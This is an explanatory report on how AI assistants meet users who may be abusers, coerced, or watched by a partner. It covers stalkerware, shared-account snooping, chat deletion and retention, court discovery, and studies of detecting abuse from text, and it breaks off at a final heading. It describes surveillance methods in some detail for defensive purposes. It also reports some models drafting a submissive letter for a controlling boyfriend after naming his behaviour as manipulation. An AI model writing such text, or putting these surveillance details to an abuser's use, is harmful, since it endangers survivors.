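# How AI assistants should respond when the user may be controlled or watched by someone else

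## Who may be behind a message: an abuser, a coerced user or someone being watched

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that responds to whatever its user types. It usually cannot tell who that user is. Most of the time this does not matter, but it does when one person controls or watches another, as happens in intimate partner violence (physical, sexual or psychological harm by a current or former partner). The same message can then come from the person doing the harm or the person suffering it.

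Most people who ask an AI assistant "How do I see who has access to this phone's location?" are probably just checking for a sharing setting they forgot about. But an abuser could ask it while holding his partner's phone, to find out whether she is sharing her location with a sister who might take her in. His partner could ask it on his orders, while he stands behind her and waits for the names. Or she could ask it alone, on a phone he goes through every evening, because he keeps turning up where she is and she wants to know how.

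Whoever sends the message, the accurate answer is to open the location settings and read the list of people who can see where the phone is. An abuser can use that list to decide whom to cut the woman off from. If she is alone with the phone, the list may give her the first solid evidence of how he finds her.

Small changes of wording would not show who is asking. The phrase "my phone" would reveal little, since abusers often buy and legally own the phone their partner carries. A victim might also send a message that doesn't mention abuse. *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), a guide for software developers published by IBM, describes a stage at which a victim has not yet recognised her situation as abuse. Someone at that stage would ask about location settings as a purely technical matter.

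### Coercive control and the technology it uses

Coercive control is a lasting pattern of surveillance, isolation, threats and rules by which one person dominates another. Evan Stark's *Coercive Control* (2007) gave the term much of its present meaning. Stark, who founded one of the first shelters for battered women in the United States, argued that a focus on injuries had missed much of what abusers do. The men he described dictated how a woman dressed, spoke and worked, and some made her keep a log of what she ate. He called this a crime against liberty rather than assault. The idea is older than his book, and Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, find it in work going back to 1979. Parliament made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in England and Wales in 2015.

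In Stark's account, control of this kind is a pattern over months or years, so a single message is poor evidence of it. A question about location sharing is one act, and many contented couples ask the same thing. His account also explains why being watched matters so much. When one partner sets the rules, looking for help can itself break a rule, and an abuser who finds out may become more violent or more controlling, which researchers and advocates call escalation.

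Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts, trackers or other technology to monitor, harass or control someone. It can be part of coercive control or occur without it, as when a stranger sends threats online.

The best figures on domestic abuse in general come from a large household survey in England and Wales. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) that 3.9 million people aged 16 and over (7.9%) experienced abuse by a partner or ex-partner in the year to March 2026. Including abuse by relatives, the total was 4.7 million (9.6%), up from 7.8% a year earlier. ONS thinks the rise is partly real, but it also changed the questionnaire, and one year's figure doesn't establish a trend. The total includes 1.8 million men, but most research on technology and abuse concerns men who abuse women, as do the examples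 below.

*Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults, published in 2023. In the survey, 51% said they had at some time experienced technology-facilitated abuse, and 37% of those said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship. This means about 19% of Australian adults have experienced such abuse in an intimate relationship. The figure covers any form of technology-facilitated abuse over a lifetime, so it does not measure how many people have a partner who is watching their phone today.

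Referrals to the British charity Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated abuse rose by more than 62% from 2024 to 2025, and the last three months of 2025 were the busiest quarter on record. Abuse itself could have grown much less, because referrals also depend on how many people know to make them.

Coercive control has no comparable estimate. ONS (2025) explains that its survey questions do not match the legal offence closely enough to produce one. Police in England and Wales recorded 49,557 coercive control offences in the year to March 2025, but that count excludes unreported offences. None of these figures covers the use of AI assistants, so nobody knows how many of the people involved ever ask one about coercive control.

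### An attacker who already has the password

Security engineers usually plan for strangers who are somewhere else and have to break in, such as criminals after money, companies or governments collecting data, and hackers out for amusement. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but they almost entirely left out domestic abusers.

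An abusive partner seldom has to hack into an account. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues ran focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. They coined the term "UI-bound adversary" for the attacker they kept hearing about. UI stands for user interface, the screens and menus that every user sees. This attacker signs in normally, with a password he knows, guesses or extorts. He then has the same privileges as the regular user and does only what the menus allow.

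Twenty of the 89 participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. In 28 cases, participants described victims who had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Once it turned bad, abusers used threats to demand passwords. Participants gave 47 accounts of abusers tracking a victim through ordinary location services, such as those used to find a lost phone. They reported confirmed spyware three times, and another 15 participants suspected it.

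These counts are not rates, because the professionals were drawing on many clients at once, every survivor in the study was a woman, and only one still lived with her partner. Still, a recent German survey suggests a similar pattern. In November 2026 the advocacy group Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt published estimates from 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. According to *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), a news summary of the survey, abusers most often signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to their own computer.

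In the Chinese edition of that summary, *伴侶與家人之間的數位暴力與手機內建的檢查* (2026), professionals reported 91.2 mentions of account or phone access per 100 consultations that involved technology, compared with 6.3 of Bluetooth trackers and 2.8 of stalkerware, which is software that secretly sends a phone's activity to another person. One consultation can produce several mentions, so these are not percentages. Counsellors may undercount stalkerware because it is hidden, but the undercount would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of more than thirty to one.

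Levy and Schneier explain why ordinary defences fail against a partner. People who live together can pick up each other's phones, including the phone that receives the login codes. In one incident they cite, a woman unlocked her husband's phone by putting his finger on the reader while he slept. A partner knows the answers to the security questions. He may also have authorised control of the account because he pays the bill or set it up. Moving out does not necessarily end this access. Refuge describes a survivor, Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the linked cloud accounts and found her at her emergency accommodation.

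He also wants control rather than money. Rosanna Bellini, who studies programmes for abusive partners, points out that designers of anti-fraud systems mostly have thieves in mind and can overlook such a partner. An assistant whose rules concentrate on hacking can overlook him too, because the UI-bound abuser only needs to know which menu to open, and assistants routinely answer questions like that.

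An abuser may not think of himself as one. Levy and Schneier give the example of a husband who wants to see when his wife is on her way home so that he can start dinner, but also to make sure she isn't going near a certain house. Both motives are real, and they can shift over time. If an assistant asked him why he wanted her location, he would probably say it was so that he could start dinner.

### What an assistant receives and what it lacks

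An assistant has only a few sources of information, which vary by product. The model, the program that writes the reply, receives the new message and the earlier turns of the same conversation. It also receives developer instructions, which are the product company's directions for how the assistant should behave. Many products add stored memory, meaning notes from past conversations, and some account data, such as a name, a language or a rough location. An agent with access to the user's email or calendar can read those as well.

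Earlier messages in a conversation are often the assistant's most useful context. If a user has spent ten messages describing an ex-husband who follows her to work, the assistant can better understand her question about location sharing. But if someone else then picks up her phone and continues the conversation, the assistant receives that person's message as another turn from the same user.

Stored memory has this weakness over a longer period, because the notes belong to an account and mix two people together if both use it. Levy and Schneier warn designers against assuming that a "personal" device has one user, or that the buyer of a product is the only person who uses it. Account data can also mislead, because the name on the account is that of whoever registered it, and in a controlling relationship that may well be the abuser.

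Developer instructions can somewhat narrow down who is likely to be writing, because a parental-control app and a shelter's website have different users. But they cannot identify the person typing, since an abuser can also open a shelter's website.

The company that runs the service usually has more information than the model, including sign-in times, devices and network addresses. Freed and colleagues suggested that online services might use differences in behaviour to flag a suspicious session even after a correct login. That could catch an ex-partner who signs in from another city. The company would have far fewer differences to detect when the abuser lives with the survivor and uses the same phone, and fewer still when the survivor types the messages herself.

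The assistant therefore cannot tell which of the three senders wrote the opening message. It does not know who is typing, beyond an account name, or whether the phone's regular user has consented to the search. Even an honest claim of permission can mislead. Levy and Schneier note that a parent or someone with power of attorney may have the legal right to consent on another person's behalf while also being the one who threatens that person's privacy.

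An assistant also has no reliable way to tell who is in the room. Levy and Schneier write that a remote website will very likely be unable to tell when someone is logging in under threat of violence. Unlike the login pages they had in mind, an assistant has users who can tell it about the danger, and a statement like "He checks my phone every night" is about the best evidence it will ever get. But an abuser can type the same sentence to get the advice meant for survivors, and a survivor whose partner is reading over her shoulder cannot type it. A voice conversation might pick up a second person speaking, but not one who stays silent.

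### The three situations

A coerced user types what another person orders them to, under threat, pressure or deception. This can happen to someone controlled by a partner, a worker in forced labour, or someone making a payment while a fraudster gives instructions over the phone. A monitored device is one whose contents another person can read, by using software or a shared login, or by picking up the device.

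| Situation | Who wants the answer | Who reads it | Whom a wrong answer can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abuser is typing | The abuser | The abuser | The survivor, who is not in the conversation |
| A coerced user is typing | The person giving the orders | Both of them, often at once | The coerced user, and sometimes a third person whom the order targets |
| A survivor is typing on a monitored device | The survivor | The survivor, and perhaps the abuser later | The survivor |

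Refusing to answer can be a mistake, as can giving too much away. A refusal can leave a coerced user to explain to an angry man why she failed to get what he wanted, or leave a survivor without the one piece of information she had a safe moment to look for.

Survivors also differ in what they want. Burne James and colleagues distinguish people who have not yet recognised the abuse, those who recognise it but may not intend to leave, those working out how to leave, and those who have left and may still be in contact with the abuser. The researchers call leaving the most dangerous time. A reply written as if the user is about to leave may be useless to a woman who means to stay for now, and could put her at risk if her partner reads it.

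A single conversation can move between these situations. A woman alone at home asks an assistant how to see who has access to her phone's location. Her partner comes in, reads the screen and tells her to ask whether the phone keeps a record of people she has removed. She is now a coerced user. If he takes the phone and types the next question himself, the abuser is the user, and he can read everything she asked earlier. One survivor in the study by Freed and colleagues had kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her partner told her that the device needed an update, took it, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. If she had been confiding in an assistant instead, he could have continued the conversation under her name.

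## How an abuser reads what someone types to an assistant

An abuser can monitor a survivor's use of an assistant in many ways, and most take no technical skill. Some let him follow her typing as it happens, while others show him past chats or only that she uses an assistant. A few leave a trace she could notice, such as an unfamiliar entry in a device list, but many leave none.

### The phone, the account and the room

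The simplest way is to look at the screen. A partner on the same sofa can read a user's message while she writes it and the reply as it appears, and the phone keeps no record that he did. If he demands the phone, he can also scroll back through every saved chat. She would probably notice that he had read them only if he typed or deleted something, because the main assistants don't show when someone last opened an old chat.

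With her password, he can read the same history from anywhere. He may already have it if the couple shares one subscription to save money. Many people sign in to an assistant through their Google or Apple account, so that account's password may be enough. From another device, he sees messages only after she sends them, not as she types. His sign-in may trigger a warning email or add an entry to the account's list of devices, but the warning may go to him if he set up the account.

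An abuser who uses a second device that is already signed in doesn't trigger even that warning. A family computer or an old phone can stay signed in to her account for months, and chats from her new phone will appear there too. If the service lists active devices, she may see an entry like "Chrome on Windows" and reasonably assume it is her own device.

An abuser may also learn about a chat from the browser history, which Chrome, Safari and Edge can share between devices that use the same browser account. The history holds page addresses and titles rather than the conversation, but assistants usually title a chat by its subject, and the browser may store that title. A man who finds "Shelters that accept dogs" in the family computer's history can guess what the chat was about without reading it. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the browser's entry.

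Stored memory can reveal what she said in chats he never opens. Suppose she tells an assistant that she is looking for a flat near her sister, and the product saves this as a note. He can find the note in the memory settings or ask the assistant what it knows about her. He might also find out by accident if he uses the shared account to plan a weekend and the assistant suggests cafés near the sister's house. Reading the settings leaves no trace, but a question to the assistant stays in the history until he deletes it.

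An abuser can see notifications on a user's phone without unlocking it. An assistant's app may show the first words of a reply on the lock screen, and a paired watch may repeat them. Emails usually reveal less, since a login code or subscription receipt shows that she uses an assistant but not what she asks. The home router may log that her phone connected to an assistant's website, which reveals about as much as the emails. She has no way to tell whether he has glanced at the lock screen or read the router's log.

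A data export gives him her past conversations all at once. ChatGPT, Claude and Google all let an account holder request one. The company sends an email about the export, but someone who reads her inbox can delete that email. If she later deletes conversations from the account, he still has them in the exported file.

What an administrator can see depends on the type of account. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, parents could link a teenager's account and set limits on it, but could not read the chats. Google's Family Link shows a parent how long a supervised phone spends in each app, which reveals that an assistant was used but not what was typed. On some business plans, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let administrators retrieve employees' conversations. This matters to a woman who works in her husband's firm, or one who uses her work account because it seems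 safer than anything at home. The account will normally show that an organisation manages it, but not that someone has searched her chats.

An abuser can watch through a camera without having access to the phone. An indoor security camera behind the sofa may be sharp enough to show the screen, and its microphone can pick up both sides of a voice conversation. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, cites earlier research that identified 39 instances of partner abuse through internet-connected devices. The only record of who watched is likely to be in the camera's account, which the abuser often controls.

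### How stalkerware works

Abusers combine these methods and swap advice about them. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) analysed five online forums where people discussed how to monitor a partner, three of them about investigating infidelity. Posters used and recommended spyware alongside account break-ins and social engineering (tricking someone into giving access).

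Stalkerware shows an abuser more than the other methods do. Someone with access to the unlocked phone usually installs it by hand. The software then gets broad permissions from the operating system and runs in the background, where it can collect messages, location, photos and call logs. Some versions also record keystrokes or take regular screenshots. The software uploads all this to a server, and the abuser signs in to a website to read it, often within minutes.

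Some monitoring services work without any software on the phone, so a scan of the phone would find nothing. Whittaker, in *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, notes that abusers can also go through the phone's iCloud account, where Apple stores backups and synced data. The abuser then sees whatever the phone has copied to iCloud, but not what the user is typing live.

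A keystroke recorder captures what a survivor types, including sentences she deletes before sending, and a screenshot captures the assistant's reply. If she deletes the chat later, the abuser still has his copy. The company that runs the assistant can do little about any of this.

Encryption doesn't protect a conversation from an abuser who has access to the phone. An assistant's app encrypts each message before sending it, and the company's servers decrypt it, so someone who intercepts the traffic sees only scrambled data. But the phone has to decrypt the reply to display it. Stalkerware can copy the text at that point, and an abuser holding the unlocked phone can read it.

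In *Celebrities’ and influencers’ private communications exposed in stalkerware data breach*, Fowler (2026) reports finding an open database of 86,859 screenshots, apparently all from the phone of one European celebrity. They showed video calls, identity documents and private WhatsApp conversations, which WhatsApp encrypts so that only the sender and recipient can read them. ExpressVPN, which published the report, sells software that encrypts internet traffic, but that would not have protected the celebrity either.

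Fowler lists battery drain, overheating and heavy data use as possible signs of stalkerware. These are weak evidence, since an ageing battery or a badly written game can also cause them, and their absence proves little. A partner repeatedly knowing things he shouldn't is better evidence of surveillance, but it doesn't show whether he used stalkerware, because he could have learned the same things from a shared login.

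Removing the software can alert the abuser, because their feed stops. Chen Yi-chun, a Taiwanese private detective, warns that an abuser who notices may destroy evidence or switch to another method. Chen's agency sells phone inspections, so he has a reason to discourage people from removing the software themselves, but the warning fits what advocates say about escalation.

### Why so many of these apps are for "parents"

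Vendors market many apps that can spy on a partner as tools for monitoring children or employees, partly for legal reasons. In the United States, it is a crime to make, sell or advertise a device knowing that its primary use is to intercept communications secretly. But parents can often lawfully monitor a young child's phone, and employers can often monitor phones they own. A vendor that advertises to parents can at least argue that its product's main purpose is legal. Google Play similarly accepts monitoring apps for parents and employers, provided they don't hide from the person being monitored.

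In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues (2018) carried out the first large study of apps that someone could use to spy on a partner. They searched the web and app stores as an abuser might, and used machine learning to help sort the results. They found several hundred such apps. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were dual-use, meaning they have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone, but also work well for spying.

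The researchers also wrote to vendors, posing as a woman who wanted to know whether her husband would notice that she was tracking him. Nearly all the vendors who replied answered without objecting. The researchers then tested antivirus and anti-spyware tools, all of which failed to identify dual-use apps as a threat. This is hard to fix because a location-sharing app behaves the same way whether the person watching is a father or a stalker.

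A later search in 15 languages found many more such apps. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) classed 3,988 of 51,868 apps from Google Play as dual-use, or about one in thirteen. The share for the whole store must be much lower, since the researchers were looking for apps of this kind.

*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* tested how far the parental label can be trusted by comparing 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 that users have to install from elsewhere. The second group had fewer features that a parent would want and tended to hide on the phone. Eight of those 20 showed technical signs associated with stalkerware, half had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data unencrypted. An app with poor parental controls and good concealment looks designed for someone other than a parent, though a parent might also have reasons to watch a child secretly. The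 paper also cites work by Molnar and Harkin, who found that several vendors advertised the same app for monitoring children and for spying on partners.

Nobody has a good count of the people affected. The security company Kaspersky reported in May 2026 that stalkerware had reached more than 34,000 mobile users in more than 160 countries in 2024 and 2025, and that it had identified 33 new families of the software. These figures come from *「科技輔助」虐待現象席捲全球* (2026), the Taiwanese news article that quotes Chen. Kaspersky counts only phones that run its own security products, so the true number is certainly higher. Whittaker, who has worked through many leaked customer databases, writes that millions of people use stalkerware every day. That order of magnitude is plausible, but such databases also include people who signed up and never managed to install anything.

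Even if Whittaker is right, the German survey of shelter and counselling staff suggests that a survivor who fears someone is reading her chats has more reason to suspect a shared password or an unlocked phone.

### Bans, prosecutions and leaks

SpyFone is the best-documented case of a regulator acting against a vendor. In August 2018 the company left terabytes of data open to anyone on the internet. *SpyFone Data Breach*, a page on the leak-checking site Have I Been Pwned, lists photos, audio recordings, text messages and browsing history in the exposed data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that SpyFone sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's devices and made buyers turn off those devices' security protections. The settlement banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business.

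Zuckerman asked the FTC in June 2025 to lift or change the order. The commission refused 2–0 that December. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner’s Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports that the commission cited his failure to comply with the original order, including alleged failures in 2023 to protect sensitive data his businesses held.

Criminal cases are rarer. Bryan Fleming founded pcTattletale, an app that recorded a phone's screen. In a YouTube video for people who suspected a spouse of lying, he said, "You see a movie of everything they've done." His website told customers not to break the law, but also claimed to have helped thousands of spouses. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that a federal judge in San Diego later fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond the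 one day he had already served. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* adds that the company had already closed after a data breach.

The investigation behind the case began in June 2021 and covered more than 100 stalkerware companies. Other prosecutions may therefore follow, but a $5,000 fine is unlikely to worry many of the companies' owners.

Leaks have been far more common than prosecutions. Whittaker counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that have been hacked or have exposed data themselves since 2017. A leak lets strangers read the messages an abuser has already read, including anything the survivor typed to an assistant while the software was running.

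The largest recent leak with data from targets' phones involved three nearly identical apps, Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie, in early 2025. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* describes a flaw that exposed messages, photos and locations from the monitored phones, along with about 3.2 million customer email addresses. Soon afterwards the apps stopped working and their websites vanished. That was good news for many targets, but abusers suddenly lost access to the phones, and some may have blamed the people carrying them.

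Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach* (2025) reports that hackers took almost 2 million email addresses from SpyX in June 2024, though the breach only became public in March 2025. The data included the Apple account names and passwords of people whom customers were probably watching through iCloud. SpyX had stored those passwords as plain text, so anyone with the leaked file could try to open the same accounts.

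The standard response to a leak can go wrong for a survivor. The site's page on SpyX recommends changing the password immediately, which is sensible for almost everyone, but this locks the abuser out, and he will notice. If he reads her email, he may also see the breach warning before she does.

Catwatchful, marketed as a child-monitoring app, was the next to leak. Have I Been Pwned's *Catwatchful Data Breach* (2025) lists about 61,600 customer records from June 2025, with passwords in plain text. The breach also exposed call logs, messages and locations from some 26,000 phones, according to Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data*.

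In February 2026 a hacker took 536,000 records from Struktura, a Ukrainian company reportedly behind uMobix, Geofinder and other tracking services. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* reports that the records included customers' names, emails and partial card details. The leak exposed the people who paid for the tracking rather than the people they tracked. A survivor still can't easily use such a leak to find out whether her partner is a customer, because Have I Been Pwned marks stalkerware breaches as sensitive and shows a result only to the verified owner of an email address.

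The database Fowler found in 2026 was much smaller, but it shows that screenshots can leak without the vendor being at fault. The person doing the spying seems to have put them online and forgotten to set a password. Fowler could warn the celebrity only because the screenshots contained phone numbers. Messages from friends and colleagues in those chats also leaked, even though their own phones had never had stalkerware.

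### What deleting a chat removes

Deleting a chat removes it for everyone who uses the account, on every device, which protects her against a partner who reads her history on the family tablet. The company usually keeps its own copy longer, but he can't open it by signing in. The table gives the rules for ordinary personal accounts as the three companies described them in 2025, though companies revise these rules fairly often.

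| Assistant | Deleting a chat | Temporary chat | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chat leaves the account at once. OpenAI deletes its copy within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. | It stays out of the history and creates no memories. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. | A saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. The user has to delete it separately. |
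| Claude | The chat leaves the account at once. Anthropic deletes its copy within 30 days, but can keep chats that break its usage rules for longer. | Anthropic calls this an incognito chat. It stays out of the history and memory, and Anthropic keeps a copy for about 30 days. | Claude updates its summary of past chats about once a day, so details from a deleted chat may remain for a while. |
| Gemini | The chat leaves the user's activity. Google can keep chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, separately from the account. | It stays out of the history. Google keeps a copy for up to 72 hours. | Facts and preferences that the user has saved remain until the user deletes them. |

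The memory column is the easiest to overlook. A woman who deletes her chat about leaving may think she has removed everything, while ChatGPT still has a saved note that she is looking for a flat. Clearing memory leaves the chat in her history, so she would have to delete both the chat and the note.

A temporary chat avoids this problem, but only after she closes it. While it is open, he can read it on the screen like any other conversation, and he can still see that the app is on the phone. Once she closes it, she also loses any phone number or list of documents in the chat that she meant to go back to.

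None of these features affects copies outside the assistant's own systems, such as stalkerware screenshots, a data export or the browser's history. On a business account, the employer's retention rules may override the user's choice. The setting that stops a company from training its models on her chats doesn't change who can open her history.

Deletion can also attract attention. If he checks the phone every evening and her history is suddenly empty, he may ask why.

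### Chats in court

An abuser who can't get into the account may still obtain chats through a lawsuit. In a divorce or custody case, his lawyer can demand records relevant to the dispute, which can include conversations with an assistant. The demand normally goes to the survivor rather than to the AI company. She can object that it is too broad or meant to harass her, and a judge then decides what she has to hand over.

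Chats with an assistant don't have the automatic protection that conversations with a lawyer have. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a defendant had made with Claude, even though the defendant later sent them to his lawyers. The government had found them on devices it seized from him. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a family court might treat a survivor's chats differently, but she can't rely on a court protecting them.

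A court can also override the deletion periods in the table. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not let spouses read each other's chats, but for more than four months users could not rely on a deleted conversation being gone in 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

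Once a survivor expects a court case, she may have a legal duty to keep relevant records, which can include her chats with an assistant. If she deletes them, her abuser's lawyer could accuse her of destroying evidence. The same duty applies to the abuser, and if he has asked an assistant how to track her phone, her lawyer can demand those chats.

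## Why duress is hard to detect from text

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her husband reads her messages every night and shouts if she has written to her sister. To reply well, the assistant has to recognise that she is describing control. If her husband writes instead, saying that his wife is hiding something and he needs to see her messages, the assistant has to recognise that he may be the one in control. If he stands behind her while she types "How do I turn location sharing back on?", the assistant has to recognise that she is not free, but all it can see is a question that people ask every day for ordinary reasons.

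The three tasks need different evidence, so calling them all "detecting abuse" is misleading. A model can be good at recognising abuse in a written account and still be unable to notice that someone is dictating the account. Almost all the published results are about abuse that the writer describes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Twenty-six described new chatbots meant to support survivors, and others tested how general-purpose chatbots answer questions about violence. The review excluded studies of people using chatbots to cause harm, so it can't show how well a chatbot recognises an abuser.

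### Abuse that the writer describes

An older version of ChatGPT was already fairly good at identifying partner violence from text. In *Exploring the efficacy of ChatGPT in understanding and identifying intimate partner violence* (2025), Zhang, Fang and colleagues collected 500 posts about partner violence and 80 about nonviolent family tension from forums where people seek help. They gave the posts to ChatGPT 3.5 and compared its judgements with those of human experts. It correctly identified partner violence in 91.2% of cases. Newer models would probably do better.

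The test included only 80 nonviolent posts, too few to measure ChatGPT's false alarm rate precisely. Even if ChatGPT had judged all 80 correctly, its true rate could have been as high as about 3.7%. A researcher sorting forum posts could accept that rate, but a company checking a million conversations would get up to 37,000 false alarms.

Models also differ in what they classify as abuse. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and made four versions of each, changing only the genders of the victim and the perpetrator. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, then filled in a questionnaire about every version. When both people were women, OpenAI's model found partner violence in 15% of the posts, xAI's Grok in 16%, Google's Gemini in 36% and Meta's Llama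 in 40%. The relative gap was wider for technology-facilitated abuse, which Gemini found in 17–19% of posts, depending on the genders, and Grok in 1.5–2%.

The researchers had no expert judgements to compare these answers with, so nobody can say whether Llama labels too many posts as violence or OpenAI's model labels too few. The study does measure how the answers change when only the genders change. For a male victim, OpenAI's model labelled 17% of posts as violence when the perpetrator was a man and 12% when the perpetrator was a woman. The other three models shifted in the same direction. A man whose wife controls him would therefore have to describe more controlling behaviour before the model called it violence, even if one could defend the difference on the ground that the same act is, on average, more dangerous coming from a man.

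Prama and colleagues kept only posts with exactly two people and a clear victim and perpetrator. This made the experiment cleaner but removed the cases where a reader would struggle to tell who is controlling whom. They also used a questionnaire to ask each model directly about abuse, whereas an assistant in ordinary use gets a request for something else and has to detect the abuse unprompted.

Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, tested that harder version. They wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location. She believes she was wrong to refuse, and asks for help with a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers sent variants of it to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five often did, and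 67% of their letters came in replies that also called the boyfriend's behaviour control, coercion, manipulation or surveillance. In one English reply, Gemini told her that his argument was manipulation and then drafted a letter in which she agrees to share her location.

A model can recognise abuse and still write what the abuser wants. The test doesn't cover duress, though a woman could well type that request with her boyfriend sitting next to her.

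*Classifying the Information Needs of Survivors of Domestic Violence* (Guan, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts survivors' forum posts by what the writer needs, such as a shelter, legal information or help with safety planning (working out which steps are safe to take and in what order). It does not detect abuse; every writer had already identified herself as abused. The researchers had only 294 real posts from Reddit, so they had GPT-3.5 write 1,922 more in the same style and trained a version of GPT-3.5 on the mixture.

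The researchers scored the classifier with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. It scored 85% on posts written by GPT-3.5, 70% on real Reddit posts and 60% on posts the researchers had translated from a Chinese-language forum. The last two test sets held only 40 and 74 posts, so their exact scores are unreliable. But a duress detector might also do worse on real messages, because nearly all of its training examples would have to be invented.

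### A writer who is the abuser

An abuser may describe himself as the victim. Chang and colleagues cite experiments by Harsey and Freyd in which observers found the victim less believable and more responsible, and the perpetrator less abusive, when the perpetrator turned the accusation around in this way. An assistant is in a worse position to judge than those observers if it hears only the abuser's side.

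A model that is good at recognising described abuse could end up helping an abuser who claims to be the victim. Suppose a man writes that his wife has hit him, lies about where she goes and is turning their daughter against him. A model that takes this at face value will conclude that he is describing abuse, and may help him keep a record of her movements. That record could be useful evidence if he is telling the truth, but if he is the abuser, the model has helped him to follow her. Training models to be more suspicious of such accounts when they come from men would protect some women but worsen the bias that Prama and colleagues measured.

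Asking the writer directly is difficult because such questions are awkward even for professionals. *Clinicians' Decisions to Screen for Intimate Partner Violence Use and Experience* reports interviews with clinicians who ask American veterans whether they have experienced partner violence and whether they have used it. Some felt uncomfortable asking about violence a veteran had used when they already knew the veteran was a victim. One clinician left that question out for patients who had clearly experienced violence, because it "didn't feel very validating". If an assistant asked everyone with a question about location sharing whether they were stalking somebody, it would insult many survivors, and an abuser could answer no.

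There seems to be no published figure for how often an assistant correctly identifies an abuser from a conversation. Some abusers reveal themselves, for example by asking how to read a wife's messages without her knowing, but a model can recognise that request as harmful without working out anything about the person who made it.

### A writer who is not free

A survivor using a monitored device chooses her own words. The danger is that someone else is reading them, which the text won't show unless she mentions it. At best, then, a text detector could find coerced users, who write what someone else has told them to.

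As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured how accurately covertly dictated messages can be spotted in chats with AI assistants, or compared what people type freely with what the same people type under threat. The closest attempt to measure this directly involved office computers.

*Cyber Coercion Detection Using LLM-Assisted Multimodal Biometric System* (Almehmadi, 2025) considers an administrator who is threatened into deleting a company's database. The proposed system uses a language model to read the administrator's commands and emails, along with company policies. It combines this with typing rhythm, mouse movements and a heart rate estimated from a camera.

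No one was coerced in the study, since threatening volunteers would be unethical. Almehmadi recorded one sequence of routine tasks, made 20 variants by adding small random changes, and spliced in stress signals from two public datasets. Half the tests also included an email threatening harm unless the user deleted the database. The system flagged coercion whenever the data contained stress signals, but also flagged 2 of the 20 sequences that contained neither stress signals nor a threat.

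The results show that the system can find signals the researcher planted. Almehmadi calls them an upper bound and warns that they don't show whether the system can distinguish coercion from ordinary stress at work, which is most of the difficulty for an assistant.

An assistant normally receives a finished message, without data on the user's typing or pulse. A company could record typing rhythm through its app, but it would be hard to interpret. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021) notes that typing rhythm also changes with injury, fatigue and distraction. *Early Detection of Mental Stress Using Advanced Neuroimaging and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an experiment in which 79% of participants pressed the keys significantly harder under stress. That experiment needed a pressure-sensitive keyboard, and other researchers dispute that typing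 reveals much about a person's emotional state.

Studies of cheating students come closer to the situation of a user typing what someone else dictates. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) considers a student who retypes a chatbot's essay from a second screen. The typing rhythms of people composing and people copying differed on average by about 1.28 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of the copied text will also flag about a third of the people writing their own words. The paper concludes that the difference is too small to use in practice. A ten-word message would also give a detector far less typing to analyze than an essay does.

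Even a tool that could always tell whether a user was typing someone else's words would not detect coercion, because people also do this freely. A daughter might type a question for her father, or a man might copy an error message from his television.

### Why most flags could be wrong

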